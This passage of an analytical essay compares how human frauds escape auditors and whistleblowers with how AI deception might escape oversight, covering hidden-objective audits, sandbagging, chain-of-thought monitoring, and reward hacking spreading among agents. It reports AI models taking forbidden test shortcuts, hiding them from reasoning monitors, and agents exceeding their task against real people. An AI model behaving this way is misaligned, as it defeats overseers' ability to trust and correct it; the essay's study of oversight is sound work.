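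Selection is harder to notice because every entry can be genuine. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount an earlier study, *InnovationEval*, in which AI agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and one run in 20 looks impressive by luck. If the agent makes 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one impressive result is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A checker who traces that result to its log will find that it is real, and needs to know about the other 19 runs to discover the problem.

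Researchers can limit selection by registering their plans before they see the results, which creates a record they cannot quietly change later. How well this works depends on how much they commit to. Bramley and colleagues found that 93% of the trials had been registered in advance, but only 5% had adequately registered plans for analysing the data.

Finally, a complete and honest record may be too large to read. If an expert needs a full day for one spreadsheet, they will leave almost all the reports unread when a system produces hundreds a week. An AI auditor can read much more, but people then need a way to know when to trust it.

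Checking a random sample takes less work than checking every entry, but the checker must choose the sample after the record is fixed, so the deceiver can't predict which entries will be checked. If 5% of the entries in a long log are false, checking 60 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A sample that size would probably miss a single false entry among thousands.

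## Who uncovers hidden fraud, and why

The frauds of Madoff, Stapel, Schön and Wirecard all came to light eventually, so they can't show how many others remain undiscovered. Such cases also leave out the frauds that an alert accountant stopped in the first week. To estimate how many stay hidden, researchers need a group of companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny than usual.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

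In October 2001 the American energy company Enron disclosed that the SEC was looking into its finances, and an accounting scandal followed. Suspicion spread to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also audited about a fifth of large American listed companies. Andersen collapsed in 2002, and its clients had to hire new auditors. Journalists, investors and the new auditors had good reason to search Andersen's former clients for similar fraud.

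In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) catalogued who exposed frauds at large American companies. They later used Andersen's collapse to estimate how many frauds nobody had exposed. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

Suppose that the same share of companies, *p*, was committing fraud in both groups. If people normally expose a share *c* of frauds, and exposed a share *s* at the former Andersen clients, then

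(exposed fraud rate at other companies) / (exposed fraud rate at former Andersen clients) = *pc* / *ps* = *c* / *s*.

The unknown *p* cancels out. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, *s* is 1 and the ratio equals the normal detection rate. For example, if frauds came to light at 2% of other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, people would normally detect a third of frauds.

| Kind of misconduct | Estimated share normally detected |
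|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to expose | 29% |
| False accounts that companies later corrected, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 47% |
| Accounting misconduct that the SEC pursued | 52% |

The economists' best estimate is that 33% of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. This estimate combines the first two rows, because new auditors were best placed to find those kinds of misconduct. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4% of large listed companies in any year were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives a total of about 10% of companies committing fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

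These are alleged frauds, since nearly all such lawsuits end in a settlement without a verdict. The 10% estimate also applies a detection rate for accounting misconduct to all securities fraud, including offences an auditor would struggle to find, such as concealing a price-fixing scheme. Using the 47% detection rate estimated from the lawsuits themselves would lower the total to about 7%.

The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. In the three years before Andersen collapsed, statistical warning signs in its clients' accounts were no worse than in other companies' accounts. Its clients also had no more exposed frauds in those years, but this is weaker evidence, because a lax auditor would expose fewer. From 2004 to 2006, former Andersen clients and other companies again had similar rates of exposed fraud. The former clients are therefore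 unlikely to have been inherently more dishonest, but they could still have taken advantage of a lenient auditor while Andersen audited them.

Andersen's clients may have committed fraud more often than other companies. In a 2009 version of their earlier study, Dyck and colleagues cited research suggesting that the quality of Andersen's audits had declined before the Enron scandal. If its clients had committed fraud 1.5 times as often as other companies, the normal detection rate would be 50% instead of 33%. A suspicious new auditor might also have corrected old accounts over a mere difference of judgement, which would make fraud look more common at those companies and detection elsewhere look worse than it was.

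Other errors would make the true detection rate lower than a third. The extra scrutiny probably did not expose every fraud, and after Enron people also looked harder at companies that Andersen had never audited. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of frauds at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would fall from 33% to 26%. The economists therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit, which is reasonable if Andersen's clients were typical.

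Even a detection rate of 50% would be poor for companies watched by professional auditors, analysts and a regulator. But that rate would not show how well any one kind of expert detects fraud, because the study counts a fraud as detected when anyone makes it public. The undetected frauds therefore include some that people knew about and kept quiet.

### Who made the fraud public

In their earlier study, Dyck and colleagues examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with over $750 million in assets. They read roughly 800 news items on each case to find out who had started the chain of events that exposed it. The company itself did so in about 30% of cases, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152 cases.

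| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who bet on a fall in the share price | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The 2007 working paper has somewhat different figures, including 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators and 14% for auditors. In both versions, the professionals with a formal duty to protect investors exposed only a minority of the frauds.

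These are shares of the frauds that came to light, so they don't measure how good each group is at noticing fraud. Employees exposed more frauds than auditors, but that could happen even if almost every employee noticed nothing or stayed silent, because a large company may have 20,000 employees and only one audit firm. The study may also undercount the frauds that employees helped expose, since some of the journalists probably had a secret source inside the company.

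Auditors' share of the frauds uncovered rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. An American auditing standard of October 2002 had given auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and they had just seen a competitor destroyed. Their knowledge of accounting can't have quadrupled in a year or two, so the increase suggests that many had already been able to find frauds they were not looking for or not reporting. A few dozen cases are too few to measure the increase precisely.

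*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers more ordinary crimes. It describes 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for, with a median loss of $104,000. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of these frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits found 15%, reviews by managers 13% and external audits 2%, although 83% of the organisations had their accounts externally audited.

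The sample does not represent fraud in general. The ACFE invited its certified examiners to describe the largest case they had recently investigated, and could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses. The investigation had to be complete and the examiner reasonably sure who was responsible. Small frauds are therefore underrepresented, and undetected frauds are missing altogether. If tips are good at exposing theft but useless against a lone, careful forger, the survey will overstate how well tips work because it omits undetected forgeries.

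The 2% for external audits makes them look less effective than they are, because an external auditor's main job is to judge whether a company's accounts as a whole are accurate enough for investors to rely on. A $104,000 theft can be too small to affect that judgement, and only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements. The frauds that external audits found were usually larger.

People may expect more from an audit than it can give. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of one of the four largest accounting firms, who described an audit as an opinion on a company's financial statements "based on information that the company itself provides". Such an audit gives little protection against a company willing to forge that information, as EY found at Wirecard.

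### Access and money

Employees come across evidence of fraud while doing their jobs, whereas outsiders have to look for it. A bookkeeper who enters a false invoice may need no special skill to know that the goods never arrived. A fraud that needs many helpers also has many potential informers, but this safeguard would disappear if the helpers were AI agents that did not report one another.

Dyck and colleagues estimated that access to inside information made a type of person about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a given fraud. This advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to the largest frauds. One explanation is that outsiders will pay for an expensive investigation when enough is at stake.

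Employees can discover fraud because they have access to inside information, and financial rewards may help explain why some of them report it. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are most relevant in industries that sell to the government, such as health care. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries.

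Something else about health care might explain the gap. Employees there may be quicker to object because patients are at risk, or they may work more closely with the managers who commit the fraud. The gap remained when the economists adjusted for whether an industry was heavily regulated and how many layers of management it typically had. But employees exposed only 27 frauds in the study, probably fewer than ten in health care, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

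Rewards could also encourage false accusations. The study found no sign of this, since the share of shareholder lawsuits that courts dismissed or companies settled for small sums was lower in health care than elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues therefore proposed paying people who expose corporate fraud in general.

American financial regulators now pay whistleblowers on a large scale. The SEC more than doubled its awards in the year to September 2026 (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, granted 15 awards totaling over $158 million (Fuson, 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). Both reports come from law firms that represent whistleblowers. The awards show that whistleblowers help regulators, but some might have come forward without the money.

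Short sellers have a financial incentive to expose fraud even without a reward programme. They borrow a company's shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. In Dyck and colleagues' cases, the share price fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the fraud's exposure. Someone who had sold borrowed shares worth $1 million would have made around $200,000, minus costs, while an auditor who found the same fraud would have earned nothing extra.

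The same incentive makes short sellers' accusations suspect, because they profit when the share price falls, whether or not the accusation is true. Short sellers also tend to stay anonymous, since a company may sue them or cut off their access to information. The economists therefore credited short sellers with exposing a fraud whenever bets against the company had risen far above normal in the previous three months. This method may overstate their role, because traders also bet against companies after hearing other people's suspicions.

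### Auditors with nothing to defend

An auditor who approved last year's accounts has a reason not to find a fraud that started two years ago, because reporting it means admitting to having missed it. The SEC had a similar problem when it asked an examiner who had already looked into Madoff to assess a new complaint about him.

A new auditor has no earlier approval to defend, and may later be blamed for any fraud it fails to report. The Andersen study fits this explanation. Auditors helped expose about 3.4 times as many frauds per company at former Andersen clients as at other companies (1 / 0.29). The new auditors were not obviously better accountants than the old ones, so their advantage probably came from being new to the client.

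This result is based on only 21 frauds across the two groups, and the new auditors also had an unusually strong warning. The total doesn't show how much of the increase came from a fresh look and how much from suspicion. Comparing clients that got entirely new people with those that kept the same partner would help. By one estimate, the partner in charge moved to the new audit firm with the client in about a quarter of cases.

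Changing auditors on a fixed schedule may expose less fraud than Andersen's sudden collapse did, because a company that knows years in advance when a new auditor will arrive can prepare its books.

### Volunteers with an old email

Outsiders with no authority and no prospect of a reward can sometimes find a fabrication if they can get the data. In 2002 the behavioural scientists Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people proofread documents better with evenly spaced deadlines than with deadlines they chose themselves or a single final one. Other researchers cited the paper more than 2,100 times. In July 2026 *Psychological Science*, the journal where the paper had appeared, published a failed replication of one of its experiments. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

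Two days before the retraction, three researchers who investigate suspicious studies on their blog, Data Colada, had begun publishing an analysis of the original data with *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026). They write that they got the data through Kyle Hyndman, who later worked on the failed replication. He had received the spreadsheets by email in 2006 and passed them on in 2023.

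The bloggers first checked that they had the right files by using the spreadsheets to reproduce all nine averages and all nine standard errors in the paper's chart of the proofreading results. They then looked for signs of tampering and found that the effect was too large to be plausible with only 20 people in each group, and that some observations duplicated others. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data in both of the paper's main experiments.

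Ariely refused to let the replication team discuss the files in their paper, saying that the files might not be the actual data. Ynet's *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* (2026) reports that he later said his records and memory were insufficient to explain the anomalies. Patterns in a spreadsheet can't establish who created them. Uri and colleagues believe that Wertenbroch never had access to the data, which would put him in much the same position as Stapel's co-authors. Ariely and Wertenbroch both asked the journal to retract the paper after seeing the analysis.

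A reader could have found one of the clues without the data, by comparing the published paper with an earlier draft that was still on a business school's website. Some of the averages had changed between the two versions, but the statistics that compared those averages had not, so at least one version had to be wrong. The bloggers think the authors changed the averages and forgot to update the statistics. They found the problem only because they were puzzled that the spreadsheets did not reproduce all the published statistics.

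Access to data did not lead to quick exposure. Twenty years passed between Hyndman's email and the public analysis. The bloggers checked the files briefly in 2023 but put them aside, partly because they were busy with a $25 million lawsuit from Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor whose work they had also questioned. A court has since dismissed her case against them. *Data Falsificada #5* (2026), which examines another of her papers using files from a co-author, recounts that Harvard fired her after an investigation found evidence of data tampering.

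The bloggers choose studies that are influential or already look suspicious, and nobody knows how many fabricated papers they have examined without detecting the fraud, so their successes can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

### What it costs to speak

Only 14% of the organisations in the ACFE's survey offered rewards to whistleblowers. Those who speak up can suffer for it immediately. In Dyck and colleagues' study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. More than a third of employee whistleblowers hid their identity. Several of those who didn't said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't".

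Some of these people may have lost their jobs for other reasons and exposed the fraud afterwards. About 29% of the named whistleblowers had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not always tell whether the dismissal was a punishment for exposing the fraud or the reason they exposed it.

Auditors also risked losing business by exposing fraud. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud someone else exposed. The companies initiated most of these changes of auditor. Only about 16 auditors exposed a fraud, so the 50% is a rough figure, but the difference is large. Exposing a fraud also did not clearly help auditors win new clients. The risk of losing a client gives an auditor who has noticed something odd a reason to accept a weak explanation.

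Journalists did better. Of the 17 who exposed a fraud, three had a better job a year later and none had a worse one. Among colleagues in similar positions, 10% had a better job and 12% had a worse one. This may help explain why journalists exposed a larger share of the biggest frauds, which make the best stories. A journalist has much less to gain from exposing a technical violation at a company few readers have heard of.

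A hotline or other formal way to report suspicions may make it easier to speak up. In the ACFE survey, frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with one and 17 months at those without. But organisations with hotlines probably have better controls of other kinds too, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference.

All these consequences might have been worse for the people who stayed silent, had they spoken. As Dyck and colleagues point out, someone who decides to expose a fraud presumably expects to gain more than they lose. Employees who expected to lose more than they gained had a good reason to keep quiet, and the data don't include them.

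## How far the human cases carry over to AI

A company that replaces employees with AI agents may lose some of the people most likely to report a fraud. In return, it gets workers whose every action it can record and whose decisions it can replay. The argument from human fraud to AI oversight has to survive both changes. It has five steps:

1. Skilled people have missed large deceptions by people no more capable than themselves.
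2. They missed them mainly because they relied on material the deceiver supplied, or did not follow up what they noticed.
3. People who approve an AI system's work also rely on what the system supplies, and have similar reasons not to follow up.
4. AI systems can produce false reports at least as convincing as a human fraudster's.
5. Checkers have no advantage over AI systems that makes up for this.

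Human fraud cases show that skilled people can miss large deceptions. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the estimate that a third of corporate frauds are detected covers only one kind of deception in one country.

The explanation for those failures carries over well to AI because it depends on where the evidence was, regardless of who was lying. EY could not have found Wirecard's missing money by studying a screenshot more closely. Similarly, an AI auditor caught nearly all the altered claims in DiscoveryAgent's report when it had the system's full record, but few when it didn't.

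An engineer who approves AI work may or may not be in EY's position, depending on how the organisation sets up the job. An engineer who reruns the code does not have to rely on the system's report of the result.

AI systems can produce convincing false material, as the forged western blots showed, but in that experiment people asked for the forgeries. Nobody has a good estimate of how often AI systems deceive without being asked to.

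The claim that checkers have no compensating advantage is the easiest to dispute, as a comparison with human fraudsters suggests.

| | Human fraudster | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Work to check | What a person or firm can produce | Potentially millions of records |
| Fear of punishment | Prison, dismissal, disgrace | None that a developer can count on |
| Possible informers | Colleagues, clerks, assistants | Perhaps only other agents |
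| Repeating the event | Impossible | Possible with a saved copy |
| Tests with known answers | Few, and awkward to arrange | Thousands, at low cost |
| Looking inside | Not possible in any useful way | Possible for whoever holds the model |

### More output than anyone can read

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how two engineers at Purdue University gave groups of coding agents a field of research and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The engineers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they say they lack the time, and for some results perhaps the ability, to decide which to trust.

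Agents' actions can also go unreviewed for a long time. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website, it submitted a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip.

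One false tip to the police is weak evidence of deception, which would require a pattern that served some goal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such incidents with other unintended actions and calls their real-world impact minimal. The developer's delay in noticing the tip is more troubling than the tip itself. It took months, even though nothing in the public accounts suggests that the model tried to hide what it had done.

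Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which dated from January. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

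Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. A person reading one of these transcripts every minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would have needed about 77 years to get through them all.

False alarms also become a burden when incidents are rare and the collection is this large. A scan that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 10,000 would have raised about 48,000 false alarms in a search for four incidents.

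Anthropic could find out in August what had happened in January because it had kept the transcripts and the models had not altered them. The SEC had no such record of Madoff's business, since his staff rewrote the firm's documents when an examination began.

### Copies, reruns and planted tests

Developers can repeat a test on a model in a way that investigators could not repeat their 2005 questioning of Madoff. They can put a saved copy in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time, such as whether a false answer would benefit the model. If false answers become more common when they would benefit the model, the developers have better evidence of deception than any single statement could give them.

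Reruns also reveal rare behaviour. If a model misreports its work 1% of the time, 300 independent runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate is one in a million, a 95% chance requires about three million runs. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may be false if it can distinguish the two.

Planted tests also help measure the checker. A hospital could slip reports with known errors among the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. Developers can also correct a model more thoroughly than a court can correct a fraudster, because retraining changes the behaviour of every copy. But the copies also share any fault that nobody has found.

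Most of these advantages belong to the company that built the model. A customer's engineer usually sees the output and perhaps some logs, but not the internal workings or the training data.

### An audit with a known answer

Anthropic tested how useful that access is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and not reveal it. They first trained it on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where it does not belong. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the errors. It also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of getting high scores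 from reward models.

Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to investigate the model, and three found the objective. Those three had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Their methods included searching the data, testing how the model behaved, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The team that failed could only question the model and read its answers.

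This fits the evidence from clinical trials and audits, where access to the underlying record mattered more than skill. But even if access made no difference, the one team that failed had a one in four chance of being the team with the least access. The teams also had an unusual advantage, because the training data included documents that almost stated the objective outright. An objective that arose by accident might not leave such explicit evidence. Since the teams examined only one model, the game also could not measure how often they would have accused a harmless one.

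AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later used an auditing game to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ordinary ones.

### Testing a deception detector

An auditing game shows whether people can find one hidden objective, but a deception detector would have to flag new outputs in which a model is trying to deceive. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet establish how well such a detector works, because testing it requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In the interrogation experiments with students, the researchers knew who had cheated. With a language model, researchers may know that a statement is false without knowing whether the model was trying to mislead.

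One difficulty with the comparison is that a model's apparent deception may be a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, but it may just have learned to respond to the name. Researchers also often get models to lie by placing them in a fictional scenario, which the model may treat as an instruction to play a part. The scenario may also change what the model believes, at least for that conversation, in which case a statement that contradicts its earlier answers could still be honest.

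Mislabelled examples could hide a serious failure. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 transcripts labelled as deceptive. If 80 of the 100 were role-play and 20 were strategic deception, the detector may have flagged all the role-play and missed all the strategic deception, which is what it most needed to catch.

Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around the problem, which they consider valuable but insufficient alone. Researchers could label cases using the reasoning that models write down, train models to deceive, or collect examples from real use. They could also target false statements instead of deceptive intent, or hope that detectors trained on simple cases will work on complex ones. Even in Anthropic's auditing game, where the researchers had chosen the model's objective, they could be more certain of how it tended to behave than of its aims.

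The labelling problem is most serious for detectors meant to recognise intent. A checker can find a wrong number in a report by comparing it with the log, without knowing why the number is wrong. But this comparison gives no warning about a system that reports accurately during tests and intends to stop later, and catching such systems is the main reason for wanting a detector.

### Reading a model's reasoning

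Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If that text reflects how they reach their decisions, a less capable checker can use it, much as a detective can use a more intelligent suspect's diary. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it watched, o3-mini.

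They were looking for reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. An obvious response is to penalise the model for reasoning about such shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that did this by accident, and cite it as an example of why the company avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

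Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

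Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. A monitor that caught every openly discussed shortcut but no silent ones would have detected 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the associated features, silent ones increased from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

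This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

An admission in the model's reasoning is still good evidence that it took a shortcut, and the model discussed most of its shortcuts openly even at the end. Reasoning that mentions no shortcuts is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, especially if training has ever rewarded such reasoning. An overseer therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before deciding how much weight to give the absence of an admission.

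Other evidence suggests that this source of information is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, in some cases faster than they had expected. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test that measures the ability did not exist yet. This ability does not prove that a model uses it to conceal anything, but it does make the written reasoning a less reliable record of the model's thinking.

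### AI systems as checkers

An AI checker can read far more than a person, so its usefulness depends largely on how good its judgement is. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tampered ML* with 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. One design in each pair came from a published machine-learning paper, and the other was the same design with a small edit that undermined it, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The typical edit changed 2% of a text of about 1,050 words, or roughly 20 words.

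The models had to pick the sounder of two designs. They saw each pair in both orders and scored only if they were right both times, so guessing would give 25%. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored about 78% to 79%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of individual presentations but got only 43% of pairs right in both orders. In one example, a model called a feature of the flawed design a red flag in one order and praised it in the other.

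The top scores are better than they look, because the researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy. A check by people with graduate training also estimated that only 86% of the remaining pairs were valid, so a perfect judge of the valid pairs who guessed on the rest would score about 90%. But the models knew that one design was worse and could compare the two side by side, which made the test easier than a real review. A real reviewer gets one design, usually a sound one, with no second version to compare it with.

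The models sometimes preferred the flawed design because it included more specific details, disclosed a weakness, or followed common practice. Human experts can make similar mistakes, such as trusting an invented reference because it has the right format and familiar names. A capable deceiver would supply these signs of quality, so an AI judge may do worse against one than it did on this test.

Using several AI judges would help if they made different mistakes. If each of two judges misses 20% of deceptions, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when the second misses half of what the first misses.

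AI judges from different companies are not necessarily independent. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to review research on how well people and AI work together, and checked their work with an agent from a different model family. The agents agreed closely, but the paper cautions that this does not establish accuracy, because models from different families may still make similar errors. Organisations can measure the overlap by giving both judges the same planted errors and counting how many both miss.

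### How cheating spreads among agents

A good AI checker may also find a problem but fail to contain it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test each. Correct code failed that test, and passing it required a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Using the trick can deceive anyone who relies on the tests, because the program appears to work.

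When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected by the reviewer. This may be because the record showed them a method that passed the test, which no honest solution could do. If so, an organisation should also remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

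Some agents acted more like a conscientious employee. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

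Insiders may therefore not disappear when agents replace people, but an organisation can't assume it has any. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model's good record in one setting may not hold in another. Vaid's own study is also limited, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

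The results also bear on how much adding more checkers helps. A thousand agents that can read one another's work do not provide a thousand independent chances to catch a fault, because one accepted cheat can change how all of them behave. Similarly, one tolerated fraud can change what employees consider normal.

### Human approval and layered checks

Most of this evidence can support the view that human approval cannot be the main safeguard. Reviewers cannot read everything, a more capable system may anticipate what they check, and a signature can reassure others without adding protection. Combining a person with an AI system does not automatically fix these problems. Across 420 papers, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the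 better of the person or the AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation.

These experiments covered many tasks and mostly had nothing to do with deception. A person may also be useful in ways that average performance does not measure, such as having the authority to phone a bank. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. That pattern fits the audit cases. An overseer probably adds more by getting evidence the system cannot reach than by rereading what an AI checker has already read.

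Others reply that institutions have always had to work with fallible experts. Banks require two signatures, compare their records with other banks' and limit what any one employee can transfer, rather than looking for a clerk whom nobody can fool. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar but broader position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they urge institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

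They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI's lead over people is largest on work that is easiest to check, such as mathematical proofs, and smaller on work that is hardest to check. The capability gap would then be less dangerous than an overall comparison suggests. But this would hold only while the chasm lasts, and even then a system could mislead an expert about open-ended work without being better at it than the expert.

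AISI's response to a failure in one of its own security tests is an example of the layered approach. AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI explains that it paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. Restricting internet access protects people even if nobody recognises what the agents are trying to do.

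The disagreement is about whether institutions can learn fast enough. American auditors exposed a larger share of frauds after Enron, but only because investors had publicly lost a great deal of money. Institutions can improve in the same way if AI failures are visible and leave time to recover. They will learn much less from deceptions that nobody discovers, and may learn too late from one that does irreversible damage. The case for layered checks is therefore strongest for everyday uses of AI and weakest for systems whose first failure could be catastrophic.

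European law combines human approval with some of these layers. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output, override it, decide not to use the system, and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. None of these duties applies before December 2027.

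The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the false police tip, but Anthropic's January incident came to light more than six months after it happened. An organisation that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then.

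Article 26 requires overseers to be competent, but neither it nor Article 14 requires organisations to measure how many planted errors those overseers catch or how many sound reports they wrongly reject. Without these measurements, an organisation can document an engineer's qualifications and still not know whether the engineer would notice a false report.
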